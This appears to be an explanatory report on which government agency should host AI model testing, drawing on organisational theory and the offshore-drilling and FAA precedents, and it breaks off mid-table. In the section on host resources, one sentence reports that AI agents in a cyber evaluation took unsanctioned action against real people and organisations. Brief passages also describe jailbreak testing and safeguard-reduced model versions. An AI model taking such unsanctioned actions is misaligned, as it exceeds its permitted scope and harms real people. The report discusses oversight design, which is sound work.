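# Which institution should host government AI testing

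## What is decided when government AI testing is given to one agency or another?

Government AI testing is the examination of advanced AI models by public bodies to learn what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. These examinations are usually called evaluations. Most of the effort goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments most value pre-deployment testing, in which the tester examines a model before its developer releases it. In the United States, the job falls mainly to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice since. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. CAISSI's British counterpart, the AI Security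 Institute (UK AISI), is a unit of the science and technology department.

Neither department was created to test AI, but each now houses a unit that does. The agency that houses a testing unit, called its host agency, supplies the unit's budget, staff rules, legal powers and chain of command. A government therefore decides much about the tests when it chooses the host.

### How a test proceeds

A tester first needs access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, but access to a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently provided versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers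 need these versions because, when a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, they also have to find out what it could explain if somebody got round the refusal.

The cheapest way to test a model is with an automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that software scores. NIST's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into choosing what to measure and with which benchmark, running the model, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation, but considers them particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short. Some benchmarks cover a single danger, such as DualChem, a chemistry-risk benchmark that the data and evaluation company Scale AI published in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through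 CAISSI partnership* (2026). More expensive methods include having an AI agent attack a simulated computer network, and "uplift" studies, which compare how far people get on a dangerous task with and without a model's help. NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until February 2027.

Testers also look for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to override its safeguards. According to MLex's summary of UK AISI's findings, the institute has tested more than 30 frontier models and found every one vulnerable, although jailbreaking them took its testers 40 times longer than it had two years earlier.

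Test results then go to developers, officials and the public. Developers who get them early can fix faults before release, and officials can warn the people who defend power grids or hospitals. The public gets documents like CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model released that June. CAISI found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026. It found the model's safeguards mixed. A reader could infer from the dates that the Chinese model trailed those American ones by four to six months.

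As of December 2026, developers take part in American government AI testing voluntarily, though pending bills would require them to submit models. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads the unclassified evaluations. A separate classified process runs under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered", and developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The White House finished the framework for this process in August but had still not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sources told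 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excludes open models. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September, described in Hiscott and Hendrycks' *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). California's frontier AI law, the subject of Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), mainly covers what developers disclose.

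### Five functions under one name

Arguments about where "AI testing" belongs tend to run together five activities that a government could hand to five different bodies.

Measurement research is the study of the tests themselves. Executive Gov describes a NIST publication that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate of its score across the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 80%. If those 200 questions are a random sample of the wider population, the standard error of the generalized figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and the true value could plausibly lie between 74% and 86%. Another model that scored 83% might be no better, so officials who compare models by their headline scores need someone to calculate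 this uncertainty.

Testing applies such instruments to a particular model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

Setting standards means writing down how everyone should build or test something. For instance, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes CAISI's work towards AI agents that function securely and interoperate. Such standards are voluntary unless another body makes them binding.

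Licensing and enforcement powers let an agency keep a product off the market or have it withdrawn. CAISI has neither power, and a clause in the June order bars reading its testing provisions as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even so, the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

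Promotion means helping the industry grow and sell. A separate White House order tasks the Commerce Department with running an export programme for American AI technology. The department also has a National AI Center that connects AI firms with federal buyers (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). Both activities are proper, since promoting industry is what a commerce department is for.

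CAISSI's own mandate covers four of the five functions, all but licensing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the mandate includes evaluations, guidelines for measuring security and help with voluntary standards. It also includes guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards. Lawyers and historians of regulation say an agency has a dual mandate when it has a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police its safety. CAISSI does not quite have a dual mandate, because it has no policing role.

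Measurement research and testing seem to belong in the same agency, since the same scarce people do both and a tester who stops doing research will soon be using outdated tests. It is less clear whether that agency should also set standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Combining testing with industry promotion creates a conflict of interest, because an official whose job is to help a company sell has a reason to dislike a bad result. The argument for combining them is that, while access is voluntary, companies may be more willing to share unreleased models with a department they regard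 as friendly.

### What the host supplies

Funding is the most visible thing that the choice of agency decides. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A unit this small is also affected by whatever happens to its host agency, NIST. In 2025, proposed cuts to NIST's budget and the departure of key staff raised doubts about the agency's capacity, as CIO Dive noted.

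The host agency's pay and hiring rules determine whom the testing unit can recruit with its budget. Civil-service agencies mostly pay on fixed scales and hire slowly, and the engineers they want can earn far more at the companies whose models they would be testing. Some agencies have special authority to pay above the scale or skip steps in recruitment. A unit in an agency without this authority has to follow the ordinary rules or ask the legislature for an exception.

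A tester also needs cleared staff and secure rooms to check a model against what the government secretly knows about weapons or hacking. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and relies on other agencies for classified ones, which works as long as those agencies have staff to spare. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and NIST says more than ten agencies belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who share their knowledge of national security testing.

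The host agency's computing budget affects what its tests find. An AI agent with more compute can make more attempts at a task and think longer about each one, so it will often succeed where the same model with less compute fails. UK AISI has therefore argued that estimates of a model's cyber risk mean little without the compute budget behind them, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", in a briefing summarised by MLex (2026). An agency short of money will complete fewer tests, and those it completes will tend to understate the risk. Better statistics can reduce the compute needed somewhat; UK AISI has released a tool that keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise. Secure facilities matter too. UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed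 at real people and organisations".

A host agency can give a tester legal power to demand access only if a legislature has granted that power. UK AISI has eight times CAISI's money and a strong technical reputation, but it still depends on companies agreeing to give it access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The American order has the same weakness, which the Congressional Research Service says could mean that major developers stay out, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find anything. Moving a tester to a more prestigious department would not fix any of these problems without a change in the law.

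Whether an agency can publish its test results depends partly on its own habits and partly on the terms that companies obtain. By default, a science agency publishes its results and an intelligence agency classifies them. But the Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so even a science agency can hold results that nobody outside sees.

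The last question is who can overrule a finding, and the organisation chart may not show this accurately. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Both sides could be right, because moving a tester closer to power makes officials more likely to act on its findings but also exposes it to the people with the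 most reason to want different ones.

### Why look at aviation, reactors and oil rigs

Government AI testing is only about three years old, so it offers little evidence on which hosts work. Older fields have decades of it. The Federal Aviation Administration long had a duty to promote flying as well as to keep it safe. The Atomic Energy Commission built up the nuclear industry and licensed its reactors until Congress split it in the 1970s. A single Interior Department agency leased out the seabed for offshore drilling, collected the revenue and inspected the rigs. Cybersecurity got its own agency, but inside the Department of Homeland Security, which also handles borders and disasters. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, a contrast with AI that the Associated Press story on ABC News also draws. In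 each field, a technical function was combined with another mission, which was promotion in some cases and revenue or general security in others. Comparing these cases helps in working out which missions harm the technical work.

The comparison is limited, most obviously because AI models are replaced much faster than airliners or reactors. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) dates the model's release to 16 June 2026 and the assessment's completion to 8 July, 22 days later. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out on 14 August, 37 days after the assessment was completed. Airliners and reactors stay in service for decades, so an aviation or nuclear regulator could take a year to fill a post and still be overseeing the same machines. An AI tester that took as long could miss several generations of models.

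The older agencies also had binding rules to enforce. An airliner may not carry passengers without a certificate, nor may a reactor run without a licence, and when those regulators failed it was often because they used their powers timidly. CAISSI has no such powers, so industry would probably put pressure on it by withholding models from testing. The older inspectors could also rely on settled engineering, whereas consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST. The lessons that carry over best concern matters such as who controls the budget and who may hold back a report, which have little to do with the technology.

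The record is also biased. Several of these arrangements are well known because a crash, meltdown or explosion led to an inquiry that opened the files. A tester that works without incident in an unsuitable department is rarely investigated. The histories are therefore much better evidence of how a host can undermine technical work than of how often it happens.

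## Why might an agency neglect a job it was not built for?

Large agencies usually do several jobs, some of which they took on long after they were founded. Staff may do an added job badly even when nobody has bribed them or objects to the job. Researchers have mostly attributed this either to the kind of people an agency hires or to which of its results its overseers can see. These explanations overlap, but they do not always suggest the same solution.

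### How a founding task shapes a workforce

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) started from the daily work of an agency's front-line staff. He argued that each agency forms its own culture around its critical tasks, which are the tasks staff must get right for the agency to cope with its main problem. He used "culture" to mean a settled way of thinking about which work matters and how colleagues should deal with one another.

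An agency starts by recruiting people for its founding task. An agency that manages forests hires foresters, and one that builds spacecraft hires engineers. These people bring their profession's standards of good work, and they care what fellow professionals outside the government think. Those who do the core work best are promoted and then decide whom to promote next. After twenty years, most senior staff have built their reputations on the founding task, and ambitious newcomers can see that working on it leads to promotion.

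Suppose the legislature then adds a second task. The agency's best people have a reason to avoid it, since years spent on it may count for little toward promotion. The unit that takes it on may have no senior official to defend it when money is short, and executives who have never done the work may not notice when it goes wrong. Wilson concluded that tasks outside an agency's dominant culture get less energy and money than those within it, and that agencies resist new tasks that seem not to fit. One of his examples was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress set up to develop a river basin. Its power engineers paid much more attention to generating electricity than to the authority's other purposes.

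An agency can also narrow its work without any new law. The Federal Bureau of Investigation long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings and did much less about drug distribution and other organised crime. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) recounts Wilson's explanation that robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, while drug work exposed agents to corruption and the bureau to scandal.

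Several cultures can also develop within one agency. Kettl (2012), in *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, illustrates Wilson's account with NASA, where officials at each level worked within their own culture and breakdowns between the cultures led to disaster. Neglect may therefore not be the only reason a new job is done badly, because people in such an agency may do their own part conscientiously and still fail to pass on what they know.

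Wilson thought agencies should keep a strong sense of mission, even though it leads them to neglect some secondary tasks. Governments can rarely match private pay, so believing in the work is one of the few things that keep good staff in their jobs. His evidence consists of case studies, though, and Biber, who accepts the pattern, calls it anecdotal. Culture is also a rather convenient explanation after the event, because if an agency did a new job well, one could always say that the job suited its culture.

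### Goals that overseers can count

Wilson's account does not explain why Congress tolerates the neglect. Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that much of the reason is that some goals are harder to measure than others. Congress delegates work because it lacks the time and expertise to do it, and for the same reason it cannot monitor the work closely, so it judges agencies by the results it can see. An agency that does well on visible goals can expect larger budgets and gentler hearings, while extra effort on goals Congress can't easily measure may bring it nothing.

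He predicts that agencies will underperform on goals that are both hard to measure and in conflict with goals that are easier to measure. An agency may still do well on a hard-to-measure goal if pursuing it helps with its main job.

The distortion can arise even when officials are neither lazy nor captured (serving the industry they are supposed to oversee) and want exactly what Congress wants. Congress cannot be sure what officials want, so it sets up a system to monitor and reward them, and the rewards follow whatever that system can measure. This makes Biber's theory less cynical than many accounts of regulatory failure, but also more worrying, because replacing bad officials with good ones would not fix the problem.

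An agency that neglects work because it is hard to measure could in principle invent better measures, but this isn't always possible. Rare animals are hard to count because they hide, and no instrument can measure how wild a wilderness is. Other measurements are possible but too expensive. One researcher estimated in the mid-1980s that tracking yearly changes in a single bird species in a single national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Staff may also have little interest in the information because they joined to do something else, so an agency's culture can affect what it measures.

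Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. An 1897 law set up the national forests to protect watersheds and supply timber. Congress added recreation, grazing and wildlife to the service's explicit goals in 1960, and in 1976 it required the service to maintain species diversity and protect soil and scenery. Yet the service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s, often causing substantial environmental damage. In a 1990 survey, its employees said it focused heavily on timber. When biologists in the Pacific Northwest began to warn in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, the service was slow to gather information about the bird.

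That last detail is probably the most telling, because the service was neglecting the measurements that would have exposed its neglect of the owl. But Biber acknowledges that congressional appropriations committees and President Reagan pressed for more timber in those years. The service may have been ignoring the statute and obeying the people who controlled its budget, in which case the explanation lies partly outside the agency.

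The measurement problem is severe in safety work because an inspector's main job is to prevent accidents. Overseers can count inspections, fines and the days taken to approve a permit, but not the explosions that a careful inspector prevented. A year without explosions is also weak evidence of careful work, since in most years a careless inspector will have none either.

Splitting the agency is one of several remedies that Biber considers. Congress could instead make the important decisions itself, or order the agency to develop better measures of the neglected goal. It could also have another agency monitor the first, with either a right to comment or the power to block a decision, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can do when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Biber doubts that splitting is often feasible, because the goals are so entangled. For example, an agency that sold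 the timber and an agency that protected the owls would be managing the same trees.

### A model of divided effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) set out the mathematics behind this argument. The paper was mainly about private firms, but one of its examples came from a public service, a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could drill whatever was on the test. In a model with only one task the supporters are right, so Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model with several.

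An agent (a teacher, say, or an agency) chooses a list of efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ). The efforts cost the agent C(t) and bring the principal, who employs the agent, a benefit B(t). The principal cannot see the efforts, only signals of them, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the expected signal and ε is random error with covariance matrix Σ. A task that is hard to measure has a large error variance. The principal pays a wage αᵀx + β, in which the vector α sets the reward for each signal and β is a fixed salary. If r is the agent's aversion to risk, the arrangement is worth this much to the agent:

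αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

The principal picks α to maximise the joint surplus, B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα, knowing that the agent will choose the efforts t that maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The last term of the surplus is the compensation the agent needs for the risk it bears when its pay depends on noisy signals.

In the simplest version, each signal equals effort plus noise, so μ(t) = t. An agent who puts some effort into every task works at each one until its marginal cost equals its marginal reward, αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ. The principal does best by setting rewards at α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′, where B′ lists the marginal benefits of the tasks and Cᵢⱼ describes how effort on task j changes the marginal cost of task i.

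Now let the second task be impossible to measure, like the teaching of creative thinking. The best reward for the measurable task becomes

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here σ₁² is the error variance of the first signal. The most important term is C₁₂. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention, C₁₂ is positive and the principal should reward the measurable task less than its value alone would suggest. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the principal should reward the measurable task more. The formula applies when the agent would do some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it, as most teachers presumably would.

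A stripped-down version shows what this means for an agency with two duties. Let e₁ be its effort on promoting an industry and e₂ its effort on testing the industry's products. Nobody pays an agency a commission, so the rewards b₁ and b₂ stand for everything that overseers can give in return for each unit of effort, such as money, praise and a quiet life. The agency chooses its efforts to maximise

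b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂² + 2g·e₁e₂)

The number g, between −1 and 1, measures how the tasks interact. When g is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both need the same few engineers or because a bad test result upsets the companies that the promoters are courting. When g is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, as when engineers learn from one job what they need for the other.

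Setting marginal reward equal to marginal cost gives two equations, b₁ = e₁ + g·e₂ and b₂ = e₂ + g·e₁. Their solution is

e₁ = (b₁ − g·b₂)/(1 − g²) and e₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁)/(1 − g²)

If either comes out negative, the agency puts nothing into that task and the other effort simply equals its own reward.

Suppose overseers reward promotion three times as much as testing, with b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.2. If the tasks compete and g = 0.5, the formula for testing gives (0.2 − 0.3)/0.75, which is negative, so the agency does no testing. If the tasks help each other and g = −0.25, testing effort is (0.2 + 0.15)/0.9375, or about 0.37. A separate testing agency has no promotion work, so it sets its testing effort equal to its reward, 0.2.

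| Arrangement | Promotion effort | Testing effort |
|---|---|---|
| One agency, tasks compete (g = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0 |
| One agency, tasks help each other (g = −0.25) | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Two separate agencies | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Separation restores testing in the first case and cuts it by almost half in the second. With these rewards, separation increases testing whenever g is above zero and reduces it whenever g is below zero. At g = 0.2 the combined agency still tests, but its effort is only about 0.08, and it stops testing once g reaches one-third, the ratio of the two rewards.

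A legislature that wants to keep the competing tasks in one agency can try to increase testing by changing the rewards. When g = 0.5, bringing testing back up to 0.2 would require raising the reward for testing from 0.2 to 0.45. The legislature may be unable to do this if testing is hard to measure, which is often why the reward was low to begin with. It could instead cut the reward for promotion from 0.6 to 0.1. The agency would then test as much as a separate one but do no promotion.

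Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. If the workers are to put in different amounts of effort, the employer should give one the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other the tasks that are hardest. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting hard-to-monitor work. This is an argument for taking testing out of an agency whose other results are easy to count. But it assumes that the employer can group the tasks in any way, and they concede that this is sometimes impossible. For example, a factory cannot assign quantity to one machinist and quality to another when both are making the same part.

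The small model assumes that separation leaves the rewards unchanged, but a new agency may lose the old one's powerful supporters. If separation halves the reward b₂, the new agency's testing effort falls to 0.1. The model also covers only how hard an agency works, so it does not account for an agency that tests diligently and then hides an awkward result.

In practice, people disagree about the sign of g. The Federal Reserve sets American interest rates and also supervises banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis Congress considered taking supervision away from it. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) recounts a March 2010 hearing at which the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, stressed the Fed's accumulated expertise. Defenders also said that contact with banks gave the Fed valuable data for setting interest rates. Critics replied that monetary policy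 distracted it from supervision, and that it might be tempted to set rates to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes. Congress left supervision with the Fed and created a vice-chairman to give supervision more weight. Combining the two tasks may well have had both the benefits and the harms that the two sides described.

### How common the problem is

The record is biased towards failures, so only a broader comparison can show whether agencies with mixed duties generally do worse. Carrigan took up this question in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), after commentators had blamed competing missions for three disasters: the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. The figures that follow come from his 2012 Harvard dissertation of the same title, on which he based the book.

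Carrigan used ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, with which the White House budget office graded almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He took only the part of each grade that scored, from 0 to 100, whether a programme had achieved its goals. He averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding. He counted an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

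This gave Carrigan 144 agencies. The 38 multiple-purpose regulators scored 47.9 on average, the 11 agencies that only regulated scored 63.3, and the 95 that did not regulate scored 56.2. Multiple-purpose regulators scored about nine points lower than the other two groups combined, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was still about 9.5 points when Carrigan allowed for each agency's budget and political leaning, and again when he compared agencies only with others in the same department. That is about a fifth of the average multiple-purpose regulator's score.

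This supports the conventional view, but mixed agencies scored about equally badly on their regulatory programmes (49.0) and the rest of their programmes (48.2). If promotion came at the expense of safety, one would expect them to do badly at regulation and well at everything else. Nor did the scores change in any clear way with the share of the budget that went to regulation. The pattern looks more like an agency whose staff are unsure of their purpose than like the worked example, in which promotion flourishes while testing stops. A survey of federal employees gives this reading some support. At mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against 32% at the others.

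The mixed agencies may still favour their other work over regulation, even though they scored equally on both. They scored 14 points lower on regulation than agencies that only regulated, but only eight points lower on other work than agencies that did no regulation. The comparison included just 11 pure regulators, so the difference between the two gaps may be due to chance.

The ratings have several weaknesses, most of which Carrigan discusses. They record whether a programme met goals that the agency and the budget office had agreed on, so an agency could presumably score well by setting modest ones. George W. Bush's budget office did the grading, and agencies with a conservative reputation got better marks. A conservative shift about as large as the gap between the Labor and Interior Departments went with an 11-point rise in the score, more than the whole penalty for mixing duties. Carrigan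 controlled for political leaning, but mostly measured it by department rather than by agency.

He argues that ordinary mistakes by the graders should not matter much, because random error makes a real difference harder to detect but does not create a false one. That seems right. A more serious limitation is that he could only compare different agencies, not the same agency before and after a merger or split. Congress does not combine duties at random. It may combine them where the problem is unusually messy, and then the agency would struggle under any structure. Finally, scores for meeting annual targets are a poor measure of how well an agency prevents the kind of rare disaster that prompted the research.

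In later work, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), Carrigan found that federal agencies with more programmes perform worse. But his formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that combining missions can still beat separating them when the underlying tasks need coordination. Confusion about priorities does harm in this model too, but coordination matters most under the same conditions that make confusion most damaging. If so, the poor performance of mixed agencies is not by itself a reason to split them, because separate agencies might have done even worse.

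### The Minerals Management Service

The best-known modern case is the Minerals Management Service, which the US Interior Department created in 1982 after congressional hearings on inefficiency in the department's offshore operations. The service leased federal seabed to oil and gas companies, collected the royalties, and policed drilling safety. The lease revenues were among the federal government's most important sources of non-tax income, according to AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)*.

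In April 2010 an explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released several million barrels of oil into the sea. Investigators soon began examining the regulator, the Minerals Management Service. Henry Waxman, a senior Democrat in the House, called its attitude to offshore drilling "laissez-faire". A month after the explosion the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and that he would separate them.

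The agency may have favored leasing over safety because the results of leasing were easier to see. More drilling brought more leases and royalties, which were counted in dollars and visible to everyone in Washington. A strict inspector slowed this down and could point only to an absence of blowouts. Biber's theory predicts that the agency would neglect safety, and many people concluded that it had. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, by the environmental group NRDC, reports that an independent commission investigating the disaster found that keeping leasing and safety in one agency had created dangerous conflicts of interest.

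Carrigan studied the service in detail and thought this explanation too simple, partly because of how the service was organized. Much of the royalty staff worked in Colorado, while the staff who dealt with drilling in the Gulf were in Louisiana. He argues that separating groups inside an agency in this way can keep their goals from getting confused, although it also makes cooperation between them harder. Given this separation, it is difficult to believe that the royalty staff made the Gulf inspectors more lenient.

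He also gives more weight to politics. Even where an agency's duties do conflict, what politicians and the public want can decide which duty prevails, and for years before the spill there was strong pressure to develop offshore oil. In the worked example, a separate safety agency sets its effort equal to b₂, but the same people still decide b₂. If Congress and the White House cared little about drilling safety, creating an agency devoted to it would not have made them care more.

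Christopher Carrigan does not think his comparison of 144 agencies can settle what caused any one disaster, and some disasters may be impossible to foresee. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he said it was necessary to resist the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster.

His reply is stronger against the official view's claim about royalties than against its claim about leasing. Distance may have protected safety inspectors from the royalty collectors, but leasing and safety both belonged to the service's offshore programme. If there was a damaging conflict inside the agency, it was more likely between those two jobs. Coordination would also be most useful there, since the people who evaluate a stretch of seabed and the people who approve a well there need much of the same information. The service also had a poor record on royalties, and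 a safety duty could not explain that. AllGov notes criticism from both parties that it failed to collect all that companies owed, along with "ethical lapses". This fits Carrigan's finding that mixed regulators tend to do badly at everything.

The department carried out the split in two steps. In 2010 it moved royalty collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue and left leasing and safety together in a temporary bureau. In October 2011 it divided that bureau in two. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, the evaluation of oil and gas resources and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over safety. Over the following years the department also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers (the valves meant to seal a runaway well) and required companies to run safety management systems. Because the structure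 and the rules both changed, a better safety record after 2011 would not show that the split had worked.

The Interior Department has now undone the second step. It announced the plan on 3 April 2026, and on 10 July Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order that recombined the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, justifies the merger on the grounds that the bureaus had duplicate executives, administrative staff and computer systems, and that their regional offices were in the same cities. The department manages nearly 2,000 active leases and carries out more than 12,000 inspections a year. It expects a single bureau to deploy its experts better, improve safety and advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

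Royalty collection stays separate, to avoid conflicts of interest. The order calls the conflict between leasing and safety "perceived" and states that reviews of the disaster traced its root causes mainly to companies' operational failures, not to the structure of the old service. But a safety regulator exists to catch such failures, so this finding does not show whether a differently organised regulator would have caught them. Oddly, the department has reunited leasing and safety, whose staff worked side by side, and kept them apart from royalty collection, whose staff already worked far away. Reuniting leasing and safety makes sense only if they help each other more than they compete, and the order offers no evidence on whether they do.

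In April, lawmakers responded to the planned merger with a mix of reservations, support and indifference, and some seemed not to know about it (*Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*, Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). Two days before Burgum signed the order, leading Democrats asked for an investigation, arguing that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

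On 3 August the department proposed, through the new administration, revising the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The announcement, carried in Oil & Gas Online as *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*, presents the revision as a step towards energy dominance that keeps strong safety oversight. The same secretary could have ordered the same revision from a separate safety bureau, though critics of the merger may see the proposal as confirming their fears. The director has until April 2027 to finalise the organisation, including who inside it has authority over safety enforcement, and until July 2027 to report to the secretary on what the administration has done about safety and inspections.

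## What did the FAA's duty to promote aviation do to its safety work?

Aviation seems to offer a cleaner comparison than offshore drilling, where the structure and the rules changed together. In 1996 Congress rewrote the legal duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, oversees airlines and runs air traffic control, but left its organisation largely unchanged. If a legal duty to promote flying had held back the agency's safety work, that work should have improved afterwards.

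### A duty to promote and to protect

The duty came from the agency's founding statute, the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*. In it, Congress listed five things the head of the agency had to treat as in the public interest. The first was regulating air commerce "in such manner as to best promote its development and safety", and the second was "the promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". The other three concerned control of the airspace, research and navigation equipment, and a shared traffic control system for civil and military aircraft. Congress did not rank the five, so the list did not put safety ahead of growth.

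Giving the FAA both tasks was less odd in 1958 than it looks now. People avoid flying when they expect a crash, so making the industry safer would also make it larger. In the model of divided effort, this means the two tasks helped each other. They start to compete when a safety measure is expensive and the accident it would prevent is so rare that passengers never think about it.

The FAA dealt with such cases by comparing the cost of a proposed rule with the losses from the accidents it was likely to prevent. Suppose that fitting a device to the whole fleet costs $300 million over ten years, and that the crash it guards against would kill 110 people. If officials value each life at $2.5 million and the aircraft at $25 million, one crash costs $300 million, so the device is worth fitting only if they expect it to prevent at least one crash in the decade. They will probably expect it to prevent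 less than one if that kind of accident has not yet killed anybody.

In 1993 the FAA declined to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in airliners' sealed cargo holds because it judged that the costs would exceed the benefits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had recommended them after a February 1988 fire in the hold of an American Airlines jet, which landed safely at Nashville. Many airliners had neither, on the theory that a fire in a sealed hold would use up the oxygen and go out. But wrongly packed chemicals had started the 1988 fire, and some chemicals supply their own oxygen.

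The promotional duty may have made that answer easier to give, but it can't be the whole explanation. In 1981, President Reagan had ordered executive agencies, whatever their mission, to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules. An FAA devoted entirely to safety would have had to make similar calculations.

### ValuJet and the words Congress changed

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire soon after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Its sealed hold contained chemical oxygen generators, which supply passengers' emergency masks. A maintenance contractor had packed them without safety caps, and they gave off heat and oxygen. The NTSB had wanted to change holds of this kind.

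Officials at first vouched for the airline, a cheap and fast-growing carrier. In June, after intensive inspections, the FAA had it stop flying, which made the earlier assurances look like promotion. FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* traces the change in the law to the criticism that followed the crash. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress that June to make safety the agency's primary mission, and the new law took effect in October. The NTSB did not finish its investigation until August 1997. It blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA, which it faulted partly for refusing to require fire protection in the holds. The FAA began requiring it in 1998.

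The U.S. Congress titled the relevant section of the *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* "Elimination of dual mandate", but the section changed less than its title suggests.

| Subject | Before October 1996 | After |
|---|---|---|
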